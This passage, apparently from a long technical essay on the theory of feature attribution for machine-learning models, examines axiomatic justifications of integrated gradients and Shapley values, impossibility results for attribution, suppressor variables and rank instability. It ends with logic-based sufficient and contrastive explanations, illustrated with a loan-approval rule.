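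Common networks can fail the second requirement. If we write "and" as a minimum and "or" as a maximum, the loan rule becomes $\min(x_1, \max(x_2, x_3))$. On the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), all three features are equal. Raising income ($x_1$) slightly doesn't change the output, but lowering it lowers the output by the same amount. The slope in income does not exist anywhere on the line, so income has no score.

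The axioms also explain why slopes appear in the formula. Suppose two models have the same slope in savings at every input. Their difference does not depend on savings, so the dummy axiom gives savings a score of zero for the difference. By linearity, savings must then have the same score in both models. A feature's score can therefore depend on the model only through the slope in that feature, as Lundstrom and colleagues prove. This result does not determine which points the slopes should come from or how much weight each point should have.

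### Path methods and Friedman's theorem

A path method answers this by choosing a curve $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input and adding up the slopes along it:

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

Lerma and Lucas show that for $x_1x_2$ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the first feature's score is the area under the path and the second's is the area above it. The straight line gives each feature 1/2, whereas a path that raises $x_1$ fully before changing $x_2$ gives them 0 and 1. Baseline Shapley averages the scores over all $n!$ paths that change one feature at a time.

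The theory of such methods comes from economics, where the problem is to divide the cost of a service among customers who demand different amounts of it. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, shows that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods. A path is monotone if no feature's value reverses direction between the baseline and the input. The theorem assumes that the cost function is smooth, that zero demand costs nothing, that more demand never lowers the cost, and that no customer's share is negative.

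Sundararajan and colleagues applied this theorem to neural networks. They claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

### The gap in the uniqueness claim

Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks, because a network's output can fall when a feature rises, and attribution scores can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues use a path that turns back as a counterexample to show that the claim is false if "path methods" means averages over monotone paths, the only paths Friedman's theorem covers.

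A simple example of such a path for $x_1x_2$ goes once around the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The first feature falls from 1 to 0 while the second is 1, which lowers the output by 1. Both times the first feature rises, the second is 0 and the output does not change. The scores are therefore −1 and 2, which add up to 1. The path also satisfies the other three axioms, but it gives the first feature a negative score in a model where raising that feature never lowers the output. An average of monotone paths cannot give such a feature a negative score.

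Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity. This axiom requires every score to be non-negative if moving features from their baseline values towards their actual values never lowers the output. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods.

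The proof turns an arbitrary smooth model into one that Friedman's theorem covers. On a bounded range of inputs the model's slopes are bounded, so adding a steep enough linear function produces a model whose output never falls as an input increases. The new axiom keeps that model's scores non-negative, so Friedman's theorem applies. The other axioms determine the scores of the added linear function, and subtracting them gives the original model's scores.

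Their paper left open whether every method that satisfies the original axioms is an average over paths, monotone or not. Duell, Seisenberger and colleagues (2024) nevertheless repeat the old claim in *QUCE*, writing that only path-based methods have the axiomatic properties, and their list of axioms leaves out linearity. Without linearity the claim is false. For example, a method could divide the change in the prediction equally among all the features that the model uses and whose values differ from the baseline. This method satisfies every axiom on their list, but for $2x_1 + x_2$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1) it gives 3/2 to each feature, while every path method gives 2 and 1.

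### What singles out the straight line

The claim about symmetry also needed a correction. Lerma and Lucas prove that if two features start equal and end equal, a strictly monotone path that preserves symmetry must keep them equal throughout. If the features start or end at different values, the axiom does not apply, and the path need not be straight. Lerma and Lucas construct such a path, though they call it artificial and see no reason to use it.

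Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give correct uniqueness theorems in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Each theorem shows that integrated gradients is the only method in a certain class that satisfies certain conditions, and the class or the conditions differ between theorems.

| Methods considered | Conditions that leave only integrated gradients |
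|---|---|
| those that use a single monotone path | symmetry preservation, scale invariance |
| all methods with a baseline | completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, scale invariance, proportionality |
| all methods with a baseline, for smooth models | completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| all methods with a baseline, for smooth models | a fixed rule for products of powers, continuity under polynomial approximation |

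"Smooth" here means analytic, so polynomials built from the model's derivatives approximate it closely. The theorem in the third row also covers networks with kinks if we add non-decreasing positivity or use a version of symmetric monotonicity that does not require slopes to exist everywhere.

Scale invariance again means that a feature's units must not affect its score. It closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found, because we can rescale every feature that changes so that it starts at 0 and ends at 1. Symmetry then forces these features to stay equal along the path, which makes the path straight, and it remains straight when we restore the original units. The theorem assumes a single path, which excludes Shapley values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify this assumption by the extra computation that multiple paths require.

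If a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, proportionality requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value. Suppose an applicant has 1 in one bank account and 3 in another, and the model cubes the total, so the output is 64. Integrated gradients gives the accounts 16 and 48, in proportion to their balances, while Baseline Shapley gives 19 and 45. The axiom seems right for two accounts in the same currency. It is harder to defend for a model that adds age to income, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it makes more sense in cost sharing. Sundararajan and Najmi also used proportionality to single out integrated gradients, but their proof had the same gap as the 2017 proof, and non-decreasing positivity repairs that proof too.

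Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's slope is never greater than another's, its score divided by the distance it moved must not be greater either, even if the two features belong to different models. Features that do not move get zero. In the cubed-total example, both accounts have the same slope everywhere, so their scores per unit of distance must be equal. Integrated gradients gives 16 per unit for both, but Baseline Shapley violates this by giving 19 and 15.

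The last theorem starts from products of powers. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ with both features at 2 and a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives the first feature 100/101 of the output, since it appears in 100 of the 101 factors. Shapley gives each feature half, an equal split that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call naive. That judgement depends on the features being quantities. For yes/no features coded as 0 and 1, $x_1^{100}$ equals $x_1$, and the exponent affects only the values between 0 and 1.

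Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method, and suggest that the less common axioms indicate where integrated gradients is the better choice. This claim is much weaker than the original, but the theorems support it.

### Choosing the baseline and the path

These theorems all take the baseline as given. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with a prediction near zero, so that the scores divide up the prediction itself. The debt rule rejects only applicants with a debt and no guarantor, so such an applicant must be the baseline. From that baseline, debt scores 0 and the guarantor scores 1. If we instead start from an applicant with neither, and extend the rule as $1 - x_1(1 - x_2)$, debt scores −1/2 and the guarantor 1/2.

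The loan rule rejects several kinds of applicant, so there is more than one valid baseline. In the rule's first extension, the all-zero baseline gives scores of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, while an equally valid baseline, an applicant with only an income, gives 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Averaging the two gives every feature 1/3. Averaged scores are still complete relative to the average baseline prediction, but they depend on which baselines are included.

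A black baseline causes a further problem for images. Black pixels do not change along the path, so they always score zero, even if the network is recognising a blackbird. Lundstrom and colleagues list several remedies, including averaging the scores from a black and a white baseline, or using training images as baselines.

Other researchers change the path, because a network's slopes can fluctuate wildly along the straight line and make the scores noisy. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses the model's slopes to decide which features to move next, and includes a proof that the resulting path preserves symmetry. Duell and colleagues learn a path from the input to a similar example that the model classifies differently, with a penalty for points that look unlike the training data. But when the path depends on the model, two models and their sum can each follow a different path, so linearity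 generally fails and the uniqueness theorems no longer apply.

### Building scores from simple functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They show that for a smooth model, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom has the form

$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \phi(x, R).$$

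The first term multiplies each feature's slope at some point $x_0$ by the feature's distance from the baseline. The remainder $R$ is the part of the model that a linear approximation at $x_0$ misses. If all features lie between 0 and 1, the remainder's vector of scores has length at most $LdM/2$, where $d$ is the number of features, $M$ measures the model's greatest curvature, and $L$ limits how much the scores can change when the model's outputs change slightly. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that all methods satisfying the axioms must resemble Gradient×Input, which multiplies each feature by its slope at the input.

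For a linear model, this is exactly right up to the choice of baseline, since $M$ is zero and all such methods agree. The bound is not very informative for models with strong interactions. For example, Baseline Shapley has $L = 2$ for $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), so the bound is 2, but the scores (1/2, 1/2) have a length of only about 0.71.

Integrated gradients does not meet the condition on $L$. The function $\varepsilon\sin((x_1 - x_2)/\varepsilon^2)$ never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, but on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) its slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $1/\varepsilon$ and $-1/\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the function approaches zero while the scores grow without limit. The bound therefore does not support the conclusion for integrated gradients, though the formula above still holds.

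Their alternative keeps linearity and starts from models simple enough to assign scores directly. With two features between 0 and 1, such a model outputs 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. If $x_1$ lies within the rectangle's range for the first feature, that feature's score is the width of the range for the second feature. Otherwise its score is zero. This is because when the second range is wide, nearly every input falls within it, so the output depends mostly on the first feature.

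A fine grid of rectangles, each weighted by the model's output there, approximates any continuous model. Linearity adds up the scores, and as the grid gets finer they approach

$$\phi_1(x, f) = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy,$$

the average output when the first feature keeps its value and the other varies uniformly. Other scores for the rectangles lead to other weighted averages of the model's outputs. Taimeskhanov and Garreau recover several existing methods in this way, including the conditional average for a single known feature. By a classical theorem, every linear method has this form if its scores change only slightly whenever the model's outputs do. Integrated gradients again falls outside, for the same reason as before.

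With uniform averages, the first extension of the loan rule gives income a score of 3/4 and savings and guarantor 1/2 each, the same values the single features have under independent removal with coin flips. The three scores add up to 7/4. The second extension gives income 5/6, so this method also depends on values that no applicant has. If a model approves everyone, every feature gets a score of 1, although the model uses none of them. Subtracting the average output would correct this, but the framework only allows this step and does not require it.

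The construction makes the choices behind a score easy to see, but it rules out very little, whereas the axiomatic approach at least excludes methods that credit unused features. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest choosing the weights by optimising a measure of quality, and they work this out for recall on a linear model. Recall is the share of the features the model uses that the method finds. Optimising it requires knowing in advance which features the model uses. Recall also ignores false positives, so a method that gives every feature a high score has perfect recall.

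## The case for defining correctness before choosing axioms

The points system showed that a model can share the loan rule's Shapley scores and still behave differently. The same can happen with two yes/no rules. Suppose a second bank approves anyone who has an income, or who has both savings and a guarantor:

$$\text{income} \lor (\text{savings} \land \text{guarantor}).$$

With an all-zero baseline, the scores for the applicant who has all three are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, but this bank would still approve her if she lost her income. The scores satisfy all of Shapley's axioms under both rules.

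Those axioms restrict how a method divides a prediction, but they do not establish what anyone can conclude from a score of 1/6. Some researchers therefore want to choose a question about the model or the data first, then define what makes an answer correct, and only then look for a method.

### Explanations as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to quantities like the mean. The mean reduces a whole dataset to one number. An attribution method likewise reduces a model $f$, a population $\mathcal{D}$ and an input $x$ to a short list of numbers:

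$$F(f, \mathcal{D}, x) \in \mathbb{R}^k.$$

SHAP values, error rates and measures of fairness all have this form. In their view, people can rely on such a statistic only if it has an interpretation, meaning that it makes some intuitive concept precise and is clearly linked to that concept. A counterfactual explanation, the nearest input that gets a different decision, has an interpretation because it answers the question "What would need to change?"

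Nobody can strictly prove that a formal definition captures an informal idea, but Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that come close. One is convergence, where several independent definitions turn out to be equivalent. For example, Turing machines, the lambda calculus and general recursive functions all define the same class of computable functions. The other is derivation, where someone lists the properties any definition must have and proves that only one definition has them.

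Shapley's theorem seems to justify an attribution method by deriving it from a list of properties. The weak step is the choice of properties, because it requires a reason why "important for the prediction" should mean a share of a total.

Attribution methods often give very different scores for the same prediction, so they cannot all formalise the same concept. Bordt and colleagues argue that the methods therefore have no interpretation, but this does not follow, since the mean and the median also differ and both have clear interpretations. The differences do show that "Which features are important?" is more than one question, and that a user needs to know which one a method answers.

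### Complete and linear scores can be no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers how a model's output changes when one feature moves a little and the others stay fixed. It proves that a large class of methods cannot reliably determine this change. The result matters to a loan applicant who wants to know whether more savings would help her (recourse), and to a radiologist who wants to know whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray (a spurious feature).

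Fix an input $x$, a feature $j$ and a distance $\delta$. The model's local behaviour is a function $g$ that gives the output for each value of the feature within $\delta$ of $x_j$. The user wants to decide between two possible behaviours, $g_0$ and $g_1$, where perhaps one rises and the other falls. She sees only the attribution $\Phi(f)$, and her decision rule $h$ turns it into a probability of choosing $g_1$. If $\mathcal{F}_0$ and $\mathcal{F}_1$ are the sets of models that behave like $g_0$ and $g_1$, two numbers measure how often she is right in the worst case:

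$$R_0 = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} [1 - h(\Phi(f))], \qquad R_1 = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f)).$$

A user who ignores the attribution and chooses $g_1$ with a fixed probability $\tau$ gets $R_0 = 1 - \tau$ and $R_1 = \tau$, which add up to 1. The theorem is that for every complete and linear method, and every decision rule,

$$R_0 + R_1 \leq 1.$$

An attribution method is linear here if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear in this sense.

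The theorem makes two assumptions. First, feature $j$ must be able to take every value in some interval that extends beyond $\delta$ on both sides of $x_j$, and the baseline must put some probability on the part of this interval further than $\delta$ from $x_j$. Second, the class of models must include every model that follows $g$ when feature $j$ is within $\delta$ of $x_j$, whatever the other features are, and that consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks, whose outputs are piecewise linear, satisfy the second assumption whenever $g$ is also piecewise linear. The theorem doesn't cover the two banks' rules because their features take only two values.

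A credit score that depends only on savings shows how the proof works. Suppose savings in the baseline population are spread evenly between 0 and 10 thousand, and the applicant has 5 thousand. One model outputs $10s$ points, where $s$ is savings in thousands, and another outputs $100 - 10s$. Both models give her 50 points, which is also their average output. Completeness therefore forces an attribution of zero to savings in both models, although saving more would raise her score under the first and lower it under the second.

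The same holds for scores other than zero. The score is her output minus the average output, and the average depends partly on people whose savings are far from hers. We can change a model's outputs for savings below 4 or above 6 thousand to give savings any score we like, without affecting the model's behaviour in between. So for any $g_0$ and $g_1$, there are two models with these behaviours and identical scores. If the user's rule chooses $g_1$ with probability $p$ given those scores, then $R_0$ is at most $1 - p$ and $R_1$ is at most $p$. The argument still holds if we add features that the models ignore, because linearity reduces it to the one feature they use.

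Any summary of a model loses information, so some different models will always share the same scores. The theorem is stronger because two models with the same scores can differ in exactly the behaviour the user is asking about. But it is a worst-case result. A rule that works for nearly every model in the class can fail the test because of a few contrived models, which trained networks may not resemble.

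### From the worst case to trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also study an average case, using the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution and the input is 1. They compare the signs of the score and the slope. If $n = 2$ and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the score is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. For $a = 1$, the score is −0.64, even though raising the feature slightly would raise the output. The signs disagree whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens 31% of the time.

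Their general result is that the sign is wrong between a quarter and half of the time if the baseline average of $x^n$ is between 1/2 and 1. This needs a further condition, such as a baseline mean of zero. Without one, the error rate can be much lower. For example, with $n = 2$ and a baseline fixed at 0.87, the sign is wrong only about 1% of the time.

Their experiments used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and examined 20 test examples. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on the altered inputs. In the recourse task, the user had to decide whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it. In the spurious-feature task, the user had to decide whether the output varied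 unusually strongly with the feature.

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some tabular datasets, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image results are weaker evidence about SHAP in particular, because the simpler methods failed too and the tests treated each pixel as a separate feature.

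Defenders of SHAP can object that these tasks concern small changes, whereas SHAP compares an input with a whole population. That defends the method but not how people use it. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

The gradient answers the local question correctly if the change is small enough, but how small depends on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues state this result with one safe distance for a whole class of models. No such distance exists for a rich class, because it includes models that are flat at the input and rise steeply just beyond it.

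Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of running the model on altered inputs and looking at the outputs. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the feature does, and we want to detect a change of 0.01 or more somewhere within 0.05 above the feature's current value. If there is one, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that interval. Eleven runs at random points will then detect the change at least 91% of the time, and will never report a change that isn't there. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that move together. For ten features, they estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. The method also requires the ability to run the model, which a rejected applicant usually doesn't have.

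### How many models an explanation rules out

A broader test is whether an explanation reveals anything about how the model treats other inputs. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts from a class of models that the user considers possible. The prediction rules out some of these models, and an explanation should rule out further ones.

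With three yes/no features, 128 possible rules approve the applicant who has all three. Only six of them give her the Shapley scores 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 from an all-zero baseline, so the scores rule out most of these rules, but not the second bank's.

Counting does not work for infinite classes, so Günther and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels:

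$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \bigl(\sigma_1 g(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n g(x_n)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The $x_i$ are random inputs, and each label $\sigma_i$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. An explanation is called informative if the set of models that share both the prediction and the explanation has lower complexity than the set of models that share only the prediction.

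A gradient is informative about a linear model because, together with the prediction, it determines the whole model. If the model may also have tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient becomes uninformative because it may describe only a wiggle. Limiting the slopes does not fix this unless we also limit how quickly they change.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP with independent removal is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, even though averaging over the whole population seems to make it less vulnerable. The scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the explained input. When features are continuous, a random input almost never shares one. A deep enough tree can therefore fit any labels at $n$ random inputs, using regions too small to affect the scores much, and adjust its other outputs to match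 the scores exactly. Trees with a known maximum depth cannot do this when $n$ is large enough, so SHAP becomes informative about them.

Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations are meaningless unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. This conclusion goes further than their theorems. They find SHAP uninformative even for sums of deep trees that each use one feature. In such a model, SHAP gives each feature exactly its own tree's output minus that tree's average. This correctly shows someone how her prediction breaks down, even though it doesn't help her predict what the model does for anyone else.

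Unlimited depth is also an extreme assumption, since a bank can disclose how deep its trees are. Another option is to guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly near the applicant. Gradients then become informative about any model with bounded slopes. But "informative" is a weak requirement, because even the smallest reduction in complexity counts.

### Suppressor variables

These results all judge explanations by what they reveal about the model. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that users often want to know about the data too. A doctor who sees that a model gives a symptom a high score may conclude that the symptom is related to the disease. This inference requires what they call the statistical association property. If a method gives feature $X_j$ a score $e_j$ that differs significantly from zero, the feature must be statistically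 associated with the target $Y$, the quantity that the model tries to predict:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y.$$

Their main counterexample has two features. The target $Y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2,$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are normally distributed noise, correlated with each other but independent of $Y$. The second feature is therefore independent of the target. It is still useful, because it reveals part of the noise in $X_1$, and a model can subtract that part.

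If the noise terms have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best linear model gives the features weights in the ratio $1 : -c s_1/s_2$. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71 when scaled to unit length. So the feature unrelated to the target gets a slightly larger weight in absolute value. Using it cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288 and raises the model's accuracy from about 87% to 97%.

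Statisticians call a feature a suppressor variable if it is unrelated to the outcome but helps a model predict it. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure normally rises with age, a model may use age to adjust a patient's reading for that rise. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients can all give suppressors non-zero scores. These scores would pass a common test of explanations, which removes high-scoring features and checks whether the model gets worse, because removing age does make the model worse.

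Haufe and colleagues describe axioms such as the sensitivity axiom as useful sanity checks that do not define correctness. In their example, no method can satisfy both the sensitivity axiom and the association property. If an input differs from the baseline only in $X_2$, the two predictions differ, so the sensitivity axiom requires a non-zero score for $X_2$, but the association property requires a score of zero.

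The model does depend on $X_2$, because changing that input alone changes the output. One could therefore object that a score of zero would misdescribe the model. Haufe and colleagues accept that some users, such as developers who want to remove unused features, want to know about this dependence. But they doubt that it is what most people mean when they say that a model "bases its decision" on a feature.

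Their second example, restated in terms of household budgets, makes the doubt clearer. Suppose a model estimates people's incomes from their rent and the money they have left after paying it, and that rent is unrelated to income. The best model adds the two numbers. If a landlord raises the rent by 100, the tenant has 100 less left over and the output stays the same. If a clerk raises only the rent field by 100, the output rises by 100. Whether the model depends on rent is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies which change they mean.

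The association property has a serious weakness, because it is based on each feature's individual association with the outcome. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two genes is active, and each gene is active in half of all people, independently of the other. Neither gene alone is associated with the disease, but together they determine it. The property would require a score of zero for both. Haufe and colleagues list discovering complex interactions between genes among the uses that explanations should serve, so their claim that the property is necessary for all such uses is too strong.

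Knowing how the data were generated is also not enough to know what a trained model does. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both relevant to the label. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data while using only the objects at the edge. An attribution method that correctly reported this would look wrong to anyone who checked its scores against the design of the images. The researchers therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand, so that they knew which pixels each network used.

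For questions about the data, Haufe and colleagues recommend methods such as Pattern, which relates the output of a linear model to each feature separately. In their first example, Pattern gives the suppressor $X_2$ a score of zero because the subtraction leaves the output uncorrelated with it. That score is correct if the question is about association, but it would mislead a developer who is deciding which inputs to delete.

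### Correlated features and competing models

Correlated features cause a different problem when a bank retrains its model. Suppose the bank's data contain two identical columns for savings. One training run may produce a model that uses only the first column, and the next may produce one that uses only the second. The two models make the same decisions, but the columns' importance rankings are reversed.

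Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings of features by their importance across a whole dataset. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model in the class.
- It is total if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. (They call this "complete", but it has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

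The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, the class contains two models whose scores put them in opposite orders. This assumption is called the Rashomon property, after the "Rashomon effect", the existence of many equally good models. A total ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking puts the same feature first for both models. But one of the models gives the other feature a higher score, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

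The result depends almost entirely on the assumption. The proof never uses the correlation between the features, and it does not require the two models to be equally accurate, or accurate at all. It shows only that one ranking cannot agree with two models that disagree. A check with the proof assistant Lean confirmed that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but not that the assumption holds for any real dataset.

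A separate theorem guarantees equally good models under stricter conditions. If swapping two features leaves the joint distribution of the data and the target unchanged, and the model class allows the same swap inside any model, then the swapped model has the same expected error as the original but ranks the two features in the opposite order. The identical savings columns meet the condition on the data. Income and debt usually don't, even if strongly correlated, because one may predict repayment better.

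Caraker and colleagues also argue that random training will produce both orders with equal probability. The argument relies on the claim that exact ties never occur, which they admit they prove only informally. But their own idealised model of boosted trees predicts frequent ties in groups of three or more features.

Instability is a problem in practice, regardless of what the theorem adds. The preprint reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Its remedy is to train many models and average their scores, which gives interchangeable features nearly equal scores and lets the analyst report a tie. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced how often pairs of correlated features swapped ranks from 18.7% to 3.7%. Even 18.7% is well below the 50% that the theory predicts for perfectly interchangeable features.

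Whether to average over models depends on what someone wants to know. A scientist looking for important variables doesn't care about the chance effects of one training run. But a rejected applicant was judged by one model, and an average over 24 others could hide the feature that decided her case.

Caraker and colleagues describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is wrong because SHAP has both properties. The theorem limits what users can infer from methods that have both.

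### Who chooses the question?

Haufe and colleagues propose that developers first find out what users need to know, then state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it against cases with known answers. They concede that no proof can show the formal problem matches what the users meant, and suggest that experts from different fields settle together whether it does.

People are in a much better position to choose the question an explanation should answer than to choose axioms. A loan applicant knows whether she wants to find out how to get approved or whether the bank held her age against her, but she is unlikely to have a view on whether attributions should satisfy the linearity axiom. This is a reason to define correctness first, even though a critic could say that doing so only moves the arbitrary choice from the axioms to the question.

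Axioms still have a place in this approach, because a derivation can start from what a particular question requires. For some questions, a definition is enough. If the applicant asks which of her answers guarantee her approval whatever the others are, and the rule has three yes/no features, we can check any proposed set of answers by going through at most eight cases.

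## Sufficiency as a logical guarantee

A rule with 40 yes/no features has about a trillion possible inputs, too many to check one by one, but a proof can cover them all at once. Setting income and savings to 1 in the loan rule gives $1 \land (1 \lor \text{guarantor})$, which equals 1 with or without a guarantor, so income and savings guarantee approval.

Adnan Darwiche, Alexey Ignatiev, Joao Marques-Silva and others hold that an explanation should come with a proof of this kind. They worry that checking an explanation on a sample of inputs can miss an input that refutes it. LIME and a related method called Anchors, for example, explain an input by sampling others near it, and Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) note in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* that both can return incorrect explanations.

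### What the proof has to show

The "for all" in the definition of a sufficient set $S$ allows no exceptions. If one input in a trillion matches the applicant on $S$ and gets a different decision, $S$ is not sufficient. Probabilistic definitions relax this requirement.

The set of all features is always sufficient, and adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so an explanation is only useful if it leaves something out. Minimal sufficient reasons do this, but a stricter standard requires a sufficient set with the fewest features. In the earlier example, where either a state guarantee or an income with savings secures approval, only the state guarantee meets this standard. The shorter reason is easier to read, but the applicant can't tell from it that she would also qualify without the guarantee.

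A weaker version of the definition covers only a small region around the input. For numerical features, it lets each free feature move by at most some distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\forall z \text{ with } |z_i - x_i| \leq \varepsilon \text{ for all } i:\quad f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x).$$

For yes/no features, we can limit the number of answers that change. If at most one can change, {income} is sufficient for approval under the loan rule, because an applicant who loses only savings or only the guarantor is still approved. If two can change, the applicant might lose both, and {income} is no longer sufficient.

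The regional version suits images, where people often care about small changes to pixels. But someone has to choose $\varepsilon$, and the guarantee covers only inputs within that distance of the original. If every input in the region gets the same prediction, even the empty set is sufficient, so the explanation contains no features.

### Why each family determines the other

For the applicant who has income, savings and a guarantor, the loan rule has two minimal sufficient reasons, {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}, and two minimal contrastive sets, {income} and {savings, guarantor}. The sufficient reasons and the contrastive sets determine each other. A set of features guarantees approval only if it includes at least one feature from each contrastive set, since the applicant could otherwise lose approval by losing every feature in the one it missed. It must therefore include income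 and either savings or the guarantor, and the minimal sets that do so are the two sufficient reasons.

For every model, the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every minimal contrastive set, and the minimal contrastive sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every minimal sufficient reason. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trace this duality theorem to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work.

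The proof uses two facts. First, a set is sufficient exactly when the features outside it do not form a contrastive set. Second, adding features to a contrastive set keeps it contrastive, because the change that altered the prediction can still be made.

Suppose that $S$ is sufficient but shares no feature with some contrastive set $C$. Then $C$ lies entirely outside $S$, so the features outside $S$ form a contrastive set, which contradicts the sufficiency of $S$. Now suppose that $S$ is not sufficient. The features outside $S$ then form a contrastive set, and $S$ shares no feature with it. Together, these give

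$$S \text{ is sufficient} \iff S \cap C \neq \emptyset \text{ for every contrastive set } C.$$

We only need to check the minimal contrastive sets, because every contrastive set contains one. Both sides of the equivalence describe the same collection of sets, so they have the same minimal members, which proves half of the theorem. The same argument proves the other half if we swap "sufficient" and "contrastive", because both facts remain true.

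By the theorem, a feature is necessary, meaning that it belongs to every sufficient set, exactly when changing it alone can alter the prediction. For example, {income} is contrastive if and only if every sufficient set contains income. More generally, the complete list of sufficient sets can be derived from the complete list of contrastive sets, and vice versa.

The applicant learns much less from a single sufficient reason. From {income, savings} alone, she can infer that any change that reverses her approval must involve her income or savings. She can't tell that she would still be approved if she lost only her savings.

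The theorem also shows how the two banks with identical Shapley scores differ. The second bank approves anyone with an income, or with both savings and a guarantor. Its minimal sufficient reasons are {income} and {savings, guarantor}, and its minimal contrastive sets are {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}. The loan rule has the same sets, but there the first two are contrastive and the last two are sufficient.

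### The deletion algorithm

The deletion algorithm finds a minimal sufficient reason by starting with every feature fixed at its actual value. It then goes through the features once, freeing each in turn and using a solver to check whether the prediction can now change. If the prediction can change, the algorithm fixes that feature again; otherwise the feature stays free.

For the loan rule, the steps might be:

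| Feature freed | Still fixed | Can the rule reject? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| guarantor | income, savings | no | leave it free |
| savings | income | yes, with no savings and no guarantor | fix it again |
| income | savings | yes, with no income | fix it again |

The result is {income, savings}. If savings go first, the result is {income, guarantor}.

The algorithm needs only one pass, with one solver call per feature. When it keeps a feature, the solver has found an input showing that freeing the feature could change the prediction. Later steps only free more features, so that input still rules out freeing this one. The algorithm does not always find the shortest reason. For the applicant with a state guarantee, an income and savings, it returns {income, savings} if it frees the state guarantee first, although {state guarantee} is a shorter reason.

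We can use duality to find a smallest sufficient set. We propose a smallest set that shares a feature with every contrastive set found so far, then use the solver to check whether it is sufficient. If it isn't, we get a new contrastive set from the solver's counterexample and repeat. For the loan rule, the counterexamples might produce {income} and then {savings, guarantor}, after which {income, savings} passes. No smaller set can be sufficient, because no single feature is in both contrastive sets.

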